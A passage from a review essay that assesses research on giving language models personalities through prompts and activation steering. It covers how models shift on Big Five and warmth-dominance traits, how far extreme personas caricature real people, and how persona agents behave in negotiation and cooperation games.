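*SAC* also reports that the older P2 portraits failed on these models. With a portrait of a warm person in the prompt, GPT-4o's warmth score rose from 4.60 to 5.00, but Gemini's fell from 4.70 to 2.90 and Claude's from 4.90 to 2.30. The paper attributes the failure to the portraits' all-or-nothing style, which is hard to believe because a description of a warm person shouldn't make a model colder. Claude's scores on the first eight traits in the paper's results were all between 2.3 and 3.1, whichever trait the portrait described. A model would get scores like that if its answers had nothing to do with the items, or if it agreed with every item, including those that count against the trait. A problem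 with the answers or the scoring seems more likely to me than a failure of the portraits.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* provides some better evidence that models can use numbers. It gave models the Big Five questionnaire responses of 816 people and had them answer nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations between questionnaires closely followed those in the human data (R² above 0.88). The models therefore extracted a lot from the numbers, but this result is again about self-reports, and about patterns across a group. It doesn't show whether a persona with a warmth of 80 talks more warmly than one with a warmth of 70.

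### Descriptions, biographies and models that barely move

*Open Models, Closed Minds?* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) is the main source for the claim that many models resist personas. La Cava and Tagarelli tested twelve open-weight models available in early 2024, with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters. Each prompt described one Big Five trait, always at its high end, using a label, a definition and behavioural examples. The models then answered a 44-item questionnaire, one item at a time, and the researchers repeated each test 30 times.

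Some models' scores changed a good deal. SOLAR's extraversion score rose by 47% and its agreeableness by 41%. Mistral 7B and Mixtral showed a 0.0% change on all five traits when the researchers set the randomness of the output close to zero. In a second test, which used the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, Mistral came out as the same type whichever one the prompt assigned, so it was right one time in sixteen. La Cava and Tagarelli call such models "closed-minded". Giving the persona a suitable occupation, such as teacher, helped some of the models that already responded to prompts, but not Mistral or Mixtral.

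The percentage changes depend on the starting scores. Llama 3 8B's agreeableness rose by only 7% because it started at about 4.7 and reached the maximum of 5, so the small rise isn't evidence of resistance. Its neuroticism rose by 233% from a starting score of 1.5. Every prompt specified a high level of a trait, so the study can't show whether these models would resist being cold or submissive.

The result for Mixtral also conflicts with that of Serapio-García and colleagues, who tested the same release and moved its extraversion score from 1.16 to 4.40. The two studies used different prompts and different ways of getting an answer, and either difference could explain the conflict. A change of exactly zero on every trait would also occur if the persona text never reached the model, though La Cava and Tagarelli say they followed each model's required input format. The two studies roughly agree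 on Mistral 7B, which moved little in both. Whether a model appears "closed-minded" therefore depends partly on the prompt and the set-up, and a researcher whose persona has no effect should try another format before attributing the failure to the model.

*Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) builds personas from interviews whose questions follow psychological theory, which gives the model material close to a life story. In three experiments, these interviews made the simulated personality data more varied, as human data are, and the personas predicted behaviour related to personality. Biographical material like this is useful for simulating a population, but it is too indirect to place a persona at a chosen point on the circumplex by itself, so it makes sense to add an explicit statement of the style.

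Example dialogue is the format least tested on its own. The circumplex prompts by Pielage and colleagues always pair sample lines with a description of the behaviour, so it is unclear how much the lines contribute.

### Do equal steps in the prompt give equal steps in behaviour?

Each step up in the prompted level probably doesn't move the model's score by the same amount, and the usual statistics don't show this. Serapio-García and colleagues report rank correlations of at least 0.80 on average for eleven of their twelve models, but a rank correlation only measures whether the scores are in the right order. If scores rose from 1.0 to 1.7 across levels 1 to 8, then jumped to 5.0 at level 9, the correlation could still be a perfect 1.

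An ordinary correlation is not much stricter. *PERSONA* adjusts a model's personality by changing its internal activity by an amount set by a "steering coefficient", and has another model score the replies from 0 to 100. For the trait "outgoing", coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2 gave scores of 23, 45, 85 and 98. The steps between scores are uneven, at 22, 40 and 13 points, yet the correlation between coefficient and score is 0.98.

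Keluskar and colleagues' study has the clearest evidence from prompts. It tested both "very unkind" agents and agents with the opposite, agreeable prompt, at level 8. The two prompts are equally far from the middle of the scale, but in the software teams only the disagreeable one had much effect. With the agreeable prompt, acknowledgements of a teammate's contribution rose from 56% to 58% of what GPT-4o's agents said, and fell from 32% to 17% for DeepSeek's. The agreeable prompt probably had little effect because the default persona is already agreeable.

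How uneven the steps look also depends on the measure. In the bargaining game, the agreeable prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of deals from 37% to 71%, almost the same amount as the disagreeable prompt lowered it. So the agreeable persona did differ from the default, but the difference showed only in a task where the model had something to concede.

The same words also move some models further than others. Between prompts for "extremely" low and "extremely" high agreeableness, GPT-4o's score moved by 3.59 points and Flan-PaLM 8B's by 1.75, so "very cold" in one model may correspond to "a bit cold" in another.

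A researcher who needs evenly spaced styles therefore has to calibrate each model by running the persona at several settings, having observers rate the transcripts, and interpolating. In *PERSONA*'s figures, for example, an outgoing score of 65 is halfway between the scores at coefficients 0 and 1, so 0.5 would be a sensible first try. Adjectives allow only nine settings, unless the prompt gives different adjectives different qualifiers.

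### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering is the main alternative to prompting. *PERSONA* does it in three steps. Another model writes five pairs of opposite prompts for a trait, one bringing it out and one suppressing it, and a set of questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record the activations, which are the numbers passing through its layers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector for the trait:

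v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Whenever the model later generates text, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations h at one chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

A larger steering coefficient α should give more of the trait, and a negative one should give less. Vectors can also be added, so in principle you can create a warm and outgoing persona by adding the vectors for warmth and outgoingness.

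*PERSONA* compares steering to prompting on Llama 3 8B, using about 90 questions per trait. Each figure in the table is the sum of the scores for the high and low ends of a trait, so a higher figure means better control.

| Trait | One-adjective prompt | P2 portrait | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.72 | 9.68 | 9.69 | 9.87 |
| Extraversion | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.45 | 9.86 |
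| Conscientiousness | 9.24 | 9.24 | 9.26 | 9.23 |
| Neuroticism | 7.18 | 9.54 | 9.79 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 6.31 | 9.21 | 9.81 | 9.66 |
| Average | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.60 | 9.61 |

The paper emphasises that, on average, steering beats both kinds of prompt and almost equals fine-tuning (further training on examples). But its advantage over a one-adjective prompt comes almost entirely from neuroticism and openness. On agreeableness and extraversion, the two traits that make up interpersonal style, a single adjective worked as well as steering. The P2 portraits also worked well in this paper, which is another reason to doubt the failure that *SAC* reports.

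The unevenness also remains with steering. "Compassionate" starts at 91 out of 100 and can hardly go up, while "self-interested" starts at 8 and reaches only 21 at the highest coefficient tested. Steering can be adjusted continuously, with settings between "very" and "extremely", but it requires access to the model's internals, which the developers of closed models don't give to outside researchers. PsychAdapter needs the same access because it feeds numeric trait scores directly into the model's layers, as Vanderbilt University's *Today's AI talks like nobody* (2026) explains.

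## Do extreme styles resemble real people?

Prompts can move a model's questionnaire score close to either end of the scale, but the model may still not behave like a person with that score. Hardly any people score at the most extreme settings, so there is little to compare the model with. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data in which people's agreeableness averages 3.66 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.72. A score of 1 is 3.7 standard deviations below that average, and in a normal distribution about one person in 9,000 would score that low. A score of 5 is only 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 30 would score that high. A prompt that says "agreeableness: 1" therefore describes a far rarer person than one that says "agreeableness: 5", even though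 the two settings look symmetrical.

### Extreme agreeableness in a cooperation game

Sakai and colleagues tested both settings on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They measured each model's default Big Five scores, then wrote the scores into a prompt with one of the five changed to 1 or 5. The model then played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The opponents were five simple programs, including one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

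Agreeableness affected cooperation more than any other trait. With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in 0% of rounds against every opponent. Constant defection scores well against a program that always cooperates but badly against tit-for-tat, where it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Constant cooperation earns 30. Without a persona, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected, which earns 32. An unfriendly person who wanted points would probably do the same, but the disagreeable persona was hostile even when this lowered its own score.

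The experiment had no human players, so it can't show how a very disagreeable person would have played. Sakai and colleagues argue that the models weren't just matching "agreeable" with "cooperate", because they adjusted their play to the opponent. They did so at most settings. Even with agreeableness at 5, GPT-5 limited its cooperation somewhat against the program that always defected. But when agreeableness was 1, the rarest setting, the newer models made no such adjustment.

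### Dark and light personas

Some studies of dark personality traits include human data for comparison. In a 2026 paper in *Ethics & Behavior*, Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 404 people in China and collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek using personality prompts. The prompts covered four dark traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) and three light ones (humanism, faith in humanity, and Kantianism, which means treating people as ends in themselves). A psychologist who helped create one of the study's questionnaires describes the results in *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, in the newsletter Beautiful Minds.

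The researchers scored the choices with the CNI model, which separates three influences on a moral decision. Each dilemma comes in several versions, which vary whether an action does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. From the pattern of choices, the model estimates three probabilities:

- C is the probability that the consequences decide the choice.
- N is the probability that the norm decides it when the consequences don't.
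- I is the probability of choosing to do nothing when neither does.

For a forbidden action that does more harm than good, for example:

P(not acting) = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I

N was lower in people with stronger dark traits and higher in people with stronger light traits. The personas shifted in the same directions, but N was close to zero for the dark ones, which according to the newsletter doesn't happen in people. When N is zero, whether a norm forbids or demands an action doesn't affect the choice. Real manipulators are rarely so indifferent, if only because openly breaking norms gets them into trouble. Human actors told to play a psychopath might also exaggerate, so ordinary people are a strict standard for judging the personas.

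The four dark traits also produced nearly the same pattern of responses, as did the three light ones, although the prompts explained how the traits differ. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because dark traits are hard to tell apart in people's choices too. *Associations of aversive dark traits and affiliative light traits with moral dilemma* (2024), which used the same scoring model, linked lower norm sensitivity to the total dark score but, among the separate traits, only to sadism. In Wubuli's human sample, Machiavellianism was also linked to lower norm sensitivity. In ten studies of economic games with more than 10,000 people, the psychologists Hilbig and Thielmann found that individual dark traits added little to predictions based on what the traits have in common. A generic "bad person" may therefore be adequate for predicting choices in a game, but it would be much less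 convincing in conversation, where a narcissist wants admiration and a sadist wants the other person to suffer.

Personas also shift other models' responses in generally the right direction. In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 with 370 people. They found that good and evil personas significantly changed the models' moral judgments, and that good traits had more influence than evil ones.

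*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models exaggerate by giving 17 open-weight models personas at five levels of the "dark factor", a single score for the selfishness that dark traits share. At level 1, the persona puts fairness before personal gain. At level 5, the prompt includes the line "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others." Each persona then chose whether to offer another player an even split of €40 or propose to keep €32. The other player could reject the offer, which left both with nothing.

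The models' share of fair offers fell from 91% at level 1 to 17% at level 5. Among people who had played the same game, it fell from 90% in the lowest of five score bands to 34% in the highest. The models' decline was about a third larger. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since a person can score in the top band of a questionnaire without being ruthless.

Ferraz and colleagues also report that the models made far fewer fair offers overall than people did (49% against 81%), but this comparison is misleading. They created equal numbers of personas at each level, whereas most people must have had low scores, because the human average is so close to the figure for the lowest band.

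Some models changed more abruptly than the average suggests. In the models that responded most strongly to the prompt, the personas were always fair at low levels and always selfish at high ones. A smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 produced even more all-or-nothing behaviour. If models switch at different levels, averaging 17 of them gives a smooth curve that looks more human than most of the individual models' curves. People with the same dark score still make different offers. Even in the top band, 34% of offers were fair.

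In another role in the game, the persona decided whether to accept €8 out of €40. Ferraz and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how selfish people behave in this role, so it can't be used to compare models with people. But the personas' words and actions differed here too. With each increase in assigned selfishness, the models' explanations mentioned fairness less and gain more, but acceptance rose from 69% to 92% at level 3 and then fell to 75%.

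### Ordinary traits in a dispute

These exaggerations might be limited to extreme prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary personalities in a longer conversation. They started with 248 disputes in which people role-played a buyer and seller arguing over a jersey ordered for a sick nephew. The two could bargain over a refund, an apology and the removal of bad reviews. Pairs of models then played out the same dispute, with personalities sampled from the range found in people, 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

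The researchers used regression to find which traits predicted each behaviour. The table shows the statistically significant links with a speaker's own traits. A plus means that speakers with more of the trait tended to show more of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | None | Extraversion +, agreeableness − | Agreeableness − | Agreeableness −, conscientiousness +, openness + |
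| Accepting an offer | Neuroticism − | None | Extraversion − | None |
| Not walking away | None | Openness − | None | Neuroticism − |
| Cooperative moves | None | None | None | None |
| Competitive moves | Extraversion + | Extraversion +, neuroticism + | None | Extraversion + |
| Returning cooperation | Openness + | Agreeableness + | None | Extraversion +, agreeableness + |
| Returning competition | None | Extraversion +, agreeableness −, neuroticism + | None | None |
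| Escalating | None | Agreeableness − | Agreeableness −, neuroticism + | None |
| De-escalating | None | Agreeableness (sign unclear) | None | Extraversion + |

The sign for GPT-4o mini's de-escalation is unclear because it is positive in the paper's table and negative in its text.

The models differ most clearly from people in agreeableness. It lowered the final score in all three models and made GPT-4o mini and Claude less likely to escalate, but it had no significant link with any of these behaviours in people. The study's design may explain some of the effect on scores, because Kwon and colleagues made agreeable agents value an apology more, as agreeable people do, and the score depends on what each side values. That wouldn't directly explain the effect on escalation.

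People high in neuroticism were reluctant to accept offers, but none of the models showed this pattern. This is weaker evidence against the models because the human pattern is itself uncertain. Nine behaviours and five traits make 45 tests, so about two should be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The human data had three significant results, compared with eleven for GPT-4o mini, eight for Gemini and four for Claude. It is therefore hard to say which traits a model should show in a dispute, but personality clearly predicted more of GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's behaviour than of people's. Small effects were easier to detect in GPT-4o mini because it had more disputes, but Gemini had only about as many as the human sample.

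The models also argued differently from people, whatever their personality. People usually established the facts first and made proposals and concessions later. GPT-4o mini and Gemini rarely spent time on the facts at the start, and the models generally made concessions earlier. GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude nearly always tried to calm things down.

### What "caricature" means statistically

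A caricature exaggerates what is distinctive about someone and leaves out the rest. For a set of personas, this can be measured by splitting the variation in their behaviour into two parts:

total variance = variance between the personas' averages + average variance within a persona

Caricatured personas differ too much from each other, and each one varies too little. A "cold" persona, for example, is always equally cold, and much colder than the "warm" one. Either fault raises Cohen's d. Two normal distributions with a d of 1 overlap by 62%, but at *PersonaLLM*'s d of 5.47 for extraversion, they overlap by less than 1%.

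A model can also caricature people by exaggerating the correlations between traits. If cold people are somewhat more likely than others to be dishonest, a model may make every cold persona dishonest.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the two parts of the variance directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 people from a European survey and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The table sets the variance of the human answers at 1. The rows for remaining and total variance are approximate, calculated from the paper's other figures.

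| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Profile's share of the total | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Effective dimensions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Two model respondents with the same profile disagree much less often than two people with the same profile. Generating the answers again adds little variation, because the variation between runs is only 12% of the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained. Part of that human variation is random error, such as careless answers. But even if half of the variance in people's answers were error, the profile would explain only 38% of the rest, compared with 70% and 73% for the models.

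The last row measures how many independent patterns the answers contain. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction, the number of effective dimensions is:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The figure can range from 1, if the answers to all fifteen questions always moved together, to 15, if they were unrelated. The models' figures were lower than people's, so their answers to different questions were more closely correlated. The profiles described survey respondents and their values, so the exact figures don't apply to interpersonal style. Models' answers are probably more closely correlated than people's there too, since a prompt such as "you are very cold" specifies even more directly how the model should respond.

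Similar problems appear when the prompt describes a real person's personality. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, had GPT-4 play real individuals with known Big Five profiles. Its scores matched the people's own closely, though less reliably as the roles became more complex. But its answers to items about the same trait agreed with each other more than the people's answers did, and the items fell into five groups more neatly than they do in human data. This kind of agreement, called internal consistency, is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. For ten items, alpha is 0.81 if the average correlation between them is 0.3, and 0.96 if it is 0.7. A high value can be a sign of caricature here, although test designers normally want one. A sociable person may love parties and still hate speaking to strangers on the phone,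 while a model that works from the word "sociable" will tend to say it likes both.

The evidence on correlations between different traits is mixed. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared 111 Italian students with two sets of 150 respondents simulated by GPT-4 Turbo. When the prompt said only that the respondent was an Italian university student, the answers varied very little and most correlations between traits fell towards zero. Adding details such as age and housing increased the variation, though not to the human level, and some correlations changed sign. The ten correlations among the five traits were modestly similar to the human ones without these details (r = 0.37) and barely similar with them (r = 0.08).

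Traits that barely vary can't correlate much, so the loss of correlation in the simpler condition may result from the lack of spread, even though it looks like the opposite of correlations that are too strong. The study is also small, with two questionnaire items per trait, and its prompts didn't specify any personality.

Newer models do better. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested whether personas reproduced 16 correlations found in people. Gemini 3.5 Flash preserved 13, Claude Sonnet 5 preserved 11 and DeepSeek V4-Pro preserved 10, and none of the models reversed any. The largest error was in the correlation between two tests of cognitive reflection, which use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. That correlation is 0.36 in people but was 0.88 to 0.97 in the personas. The models seem to have made each persona reflective on either every puzzle or none. Other correlations were too weak.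 For example, the correlation between conscientiousness and extraversion is 0.18 in people but was about zero in some runs.

Models don't always exaggerate the differences between personas. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that models told to maximise neuroticism or psychoticism, a trait that includes hostility, tended to soften these traits. This may be related to the difficulty models have with villains. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more detailed descriptions made personas less distinct from each other, both in the models' internal activity and in their behaviour. A short prompt that names one trait may therefore produce a caricature, and adding a long biography may bring the persona closer to the model's usual manner.

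### Can personas on the same model be told apart?

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a simulated social network in which five open-weight models played 43 personas. Each persona came from the profile of an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the prompt included the agent's name, biography and up to five of its old posts. The researchers then trained a simple program to identify the writer of a post or comment from its words and letter sequences.

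The program identified the right persona 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. The personas were also distinguishable within each model, with accuracy ranging from 9 times chance for Qwen to 22 times for Gemma. But many of the clues may have been about subject matter. For example, one persona was an analyst of the "agent economy", and a program that counts words could identify that persona by its topics even if it wrote in the same style as the others. The program would probably be less accurate for personas that differ only in warmth and dominance and all discuss the same refund.

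The same program identified the underlying model 92% of the time, and was nearly as accurate for personas it hadn't seen in training. When Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the posts for each combination of model and persona, each average was usually closest to that of the same model with a different persona, so changing the persona changed the writing less than changing the model did. An experimenter who compares a cold persona on one model with a warm persona on another may therefore be measuring the difference between the models.

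### When does it matter?

Caricature matters most when the personas are meant to represent a population. Suppose a researcher uses Gemini's simulated respondents to decide how many people to recruit for a survey comparing two groups. For a given difference between the averages, the number needed is proportional to the variance within each group. Gemini's remaining variance in the table above is a third of the human figure, so the researcher would recruit about a third of the people required. If the model also exaggerates the difference between the groups, the researcher would recruit even fewer.

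Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents can be useful for testing a questionnaire, comparing broad groups and finding the likely direction of an effect. They advise against using them to predict what an individual will say or how people within a group differ. The dark persona results support this distinction, since the direction of the effect was right but its size was wrong.

A persona used as a controlled stimulus has a different purpose. In a study of how people negotiate with a cold counterpart, every participant should face the same coldness, so variation within the persona is unwanted. Even an exaggerated style can be useful, just as a pure tone is useful in a hearing test, as long as the researcher doesn't assume that a real cold negotiator would have the same effect.

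The persona still has to react believably to the participant. Hospital staff who practise with a simulated angry patient need to see the patient calm down when they handle the complaint well. A patient as inflexible as the GPT-5 player that never cooperated would teach them that nothing they say makes a difference.

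## Can models combine traits that rarely go together?

A prompt can name any combination of traits, and *PersonaLLM* used 32 of them, but the model then has to show those traits together to the same counterpart. Negotiation researchers care most about combining warmth with dominance, which their theory recommends and people struggle to sustain. This combination isn't especially rare compared with others. Warmth and dominance are nearly unrelated in people, so a very warm and very dominant person should be about as rare as a very cold and very dominant one. If models do worse at warm dominance than at the other corners of the circumplex, its rarity among people can't be the reason.

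### Warm and dominant negotiators

Most of the evidence on this pairing comes from a negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. According to *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), MIT Sloan's announcement of the resulting PNAS paper, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for the agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. In one scenario the agents haggled over the price of a chair. The other two, a rental contract and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini.

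A second model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth and dominance. One researcher independently rated some of the prompts as a check. The table shows four of the entries.

| Agent | Warmth | Dominance | Instructions in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | Build rapport, and use what you learn to get the best terms |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 25 | Be nice whatever happens, and keep thanking the other side |
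| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | Lie, threaten and attack in order to win |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | Be the worst negotiator possible |

Therapist 2.0 is the main example of a negotiation prompt that combines warmth with dominance. MIT Sloan reports that it was good at reaching deals, claiming value for itself, creating value for both sides and leaving a good impression. The Art of the Deal, a cold and dominant prompt, struggled to claim value because counterparts often walked away. But it also called for lies and personal attacks, which may have hurt its results more than coldness or dominance did.

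The averages across all agents are better evidence than two examples. The next table is based on an earlier version of the paper, which analysed about 120,000 negotiations. It shows how results in the rental and job scenarios changed when a prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait and the same on the other. A typical deal was worth about 1,800 points to an agent. The chances of a deal are calculated from the paper's regression, for warmth scores of 25 and 75.

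| Outcome | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | From 62% to 69% | No clear change |
| Own points, all negotiations | +130 | No clear change |
| Own points, deals only | −30 | +21 |
| Joint value, deals only | No clear change | −6 |
| Counterpart's rating, all negotiations | +0.3 | No clear change |
| Counterpart's rating, deals only | No clear change | No clear change |

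Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, summarizes the findings as warmth helping agents reach deals and dominance helping them claim value. Both directions are correct, but the effects are very different in size. Dominance added 21 points, about 1% of a typical deal, which didn't make up for the 30 points lost through warmth. Nearly all the advantage of a warm and dominant prompt therefore came from its warmth. In the chair negotiation, neither the warmth score nor the dominance score was significantly related to the value an agent claimed.

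Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether warmth and dominance together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. They found no significant extra effect on any outcome, so there is no sign that the combination brought an added benefit or that warmth cancelled out dominance. However, the test could hardly have detected cancellation, because dominance had so little effect.

### Did the agents do what the prompts asked?

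The warmth and dominance scores describe the prompts, not the agents' behaviour. It is also unclear what a score of 0 means, because GPT-4.5 was scoring how strongly each prompt emphasised a trait. The Loser prompt doesn't mention manner, so its 0 for warmth doesn't mean the agent is cold. An agent given such a prompt probably keeps much of the friendly default persona.

The dominance score also mixes a dominant manner with hard bargaining. Therapist 2.0's prompt includes instructions to open with an extreme offer and never reveal the agent's limit, but also to agree with any criticism, repeat back what the other side says and ask about their lives. On the circumplex, those last three behaviours are warm and rather deferential. The agent may therefore have been warm and submissive in how it talked while making aggressive offers. That fits the advice to be soft on the people and hard on the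 problem, but it is easier than being both warm and dominant in manner, because the agent can limit its toughness to the offers.

The transcripts show that the prompts changed how the agents talked, and warmth had the clearer effect. Agents with warmer prompts expressed gratitude more often (r = 0.67), while those with more dominant prompts asked more direct questions (r = 0.31) and used fewer subjunctive phrases (r = −0.41). Some of the gratitude came from following a direct instruction, since Mr. Nice Guy's prompt includes one to express thanks. Each correlation also concerns one trait across all the agents, so it doesn't show whether any agent combined warmth with dominance. Dominance could correlate with direct questions because cold, dominant agents asked a lot of them, even if warm, dominant agents showed only warmth.

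The counterparts' ratings don't show whether the agents combined these traits either. After a deal, AI counterparts gave nearly every agent about the same rating, around 5.7, so these ratings mostly reflect whether there was a deal. Ratings from people who negotiated with the agents correlated with the AI ratings at 0.54, but the questionnaire measured how the negotiation went for the counterpart, not whether the agent was warm or took charge.

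The competition is therefore good evidence that warm prompts improve results among agents of this kind, but weak evidence that an agent told to be warm and dominant reliably becomes both. A direct test would take little work because the transcripts already exist. Raters who hadn't seen the prompts could score how warm and dominant the agents were in a sample of conversations, including some by agents whose prompts scored high on both traits.

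### Text from around the circumplex

*PsychAdapter* feeds trait scores directly into a model's layers instead of describing the traits in a prompt. The signal sent to each layer is a linear function of the scores, so the signal for two traits is the sum of the signals for each. A researcher can therefore request a combination that was rare among the people who wrote the training text, though the output may not read as if such a person wrote it.

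The researchers used this to generate text for each region of the circumplex, after converting warmth and dominance into extraversion and agreeableness. The published conversion appears to swap the two trait names. The table shows the effect on a persona 3 standard deviations from the centre.

| Persona | As printed | With the names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Purely dominant | Extraversion −1.1, agreeableness +2.8 | Extraversion +2.8, agreeableness −1.1 |
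| Equally warm and dominant | Extraversion +1.1, agreeableness +2.8 | Extraversion +2.8, agreeableness +1.1 |

Under the printed formula, the purely dominant persona would be quiet and very kind. The warm and dominant persona would be less affected because both traits stay positive, but it would be too kind and not outgoing enough. The researchers say their text matched the theory, so the mistake may be only in the printed version. If the software used the printed formula, the examples for the dominant region came from the wrong personality.

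No independent rater checked the circumplex text, but two personality psychologists sorted groups of five single-trait samples into low, neutral and high, and got 87% right, compared with 33% by chance. Two mental health experts identified combinations of age with depression or life satisfaction without a mistake. These combinations were fairly easy to identify because age showed in the subject matter. Young writers mentioned school and parents and older ones mentioned spouses and children, so the mood could vary independently. The researchers acknowledge that their examples combining several personality traits are illustrations and need a proper evaluation.

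All the circumplex samples also continued the phrase "I like to", which invites talk about hobbies. A domineering person and a timid one can both like fishing, so seeing how someone treats others requires text addressed to another person.

### Opinions that don't fit the person

The best measurements of clashing traits concern opinions rather than manner. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) provide the first in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who wants to increase military spending. They combined 60 opinions on politics, race and gender from Pew surveys with labels such as "liberal" or "female". Seven models wrote statements as each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. Its judgments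 agreed closely with crowdworkers' on a sample of 1,200 statements.

The table shows how often the statements supported the assigned opinion.

| Topic | Opinion alone | With a label that fits | With a label that clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the clashing personas scored 9.7 percentage points lower than the fitting ones, which the paper describes as 9.7% less steerable. The first column helps explain this gap, as it shows that adding a fitting label made almost no difference, while adding a clashing one made the models worse at expressing an opinion they could otherwise express. The models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion for the label, even though the prompt explicitly assigned the opposite one. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the label.

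These are old models, and the strongest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had almost no gap on race or gender, but its score on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%. Incongruous people are also more common than the name suggests. In the survey data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

More recently, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to solve the problem with extra training. Their method, QuirkyMind, represents a person's background both as ordinary text and as a short numerical summary. One training step then pulls the persona's internal representation towards the person's real answer to a survey question, by minimising:

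loss = −log( exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s(r′)) )

Here s(r) measures how similar the representation is to the real answer r, and the sum is over all possible answers r′. The loss is small when the representation is much closer to the real answer than to the others, even if that answer is unusual for someone with that background. Another step trains the model to put the answer into words.

Chu and colleagues tested how well three small models predict people's answers, and reported accuracy separately for answers that were typical and atypical of the person's group. The table gives the results for two of the models.

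| Model and method | Typical answers | Atypical answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, background only | 29.3% | 27.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, QuirkyMind | 39.8% | 36.5% | 3.3 |
| Mistral 3, background only | 28.5% | 26.8% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 3, QuirkyMind | 40.6% | 38.2% | 2.4 |

QuirkyMind improved both typical and atypical answers, but the gap between them grew slightly, so it did not make incongruous personas any easier relative to the rest. Some of the improvement may come from extra information, because QuirkyMind's prompts included the person's answers to earlier questions. "Atypical" is also a loose category, covering 61% of the cases in the full dataset.

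The results for the third model, Llama 3.1, contradict each other. Its accuracy on politics with QuirkyMind is 48.4% overall, but 17.9% on typical answers and 12.3% on atypical ones. No average of those two figures can be 48.4%. The paper uses Llama's result on politics as its main example of overcoming stereotypes.

By Liu and colleagues' definition, a warm and dominant persona isn't incongruous, since neither trait makes the other less likely. The label effect would carry over to interpersonal style only if the words for these traits have associations that the traits themselves lack. They may well have them, since the usual adjectives for agreeableness mix kindness with deference. A model told to be kind could then become deferential too, just as a model told to be liberal changed its view of military spending.

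Interpersonal traits can also conflict in the wording itself, unlike opinions. If a manager changes "Send me the report by noon" to "Would you mind sending me the report by noon?", the request becomes warmer but less commanding. A statement can fully support military spending whoever makes it. The direction of the effect may therefore carry over to manner, with a trait word pulling the model towards the traits that usually accompany it, but the 9.7-point figure does not.

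### One trait, several impressions

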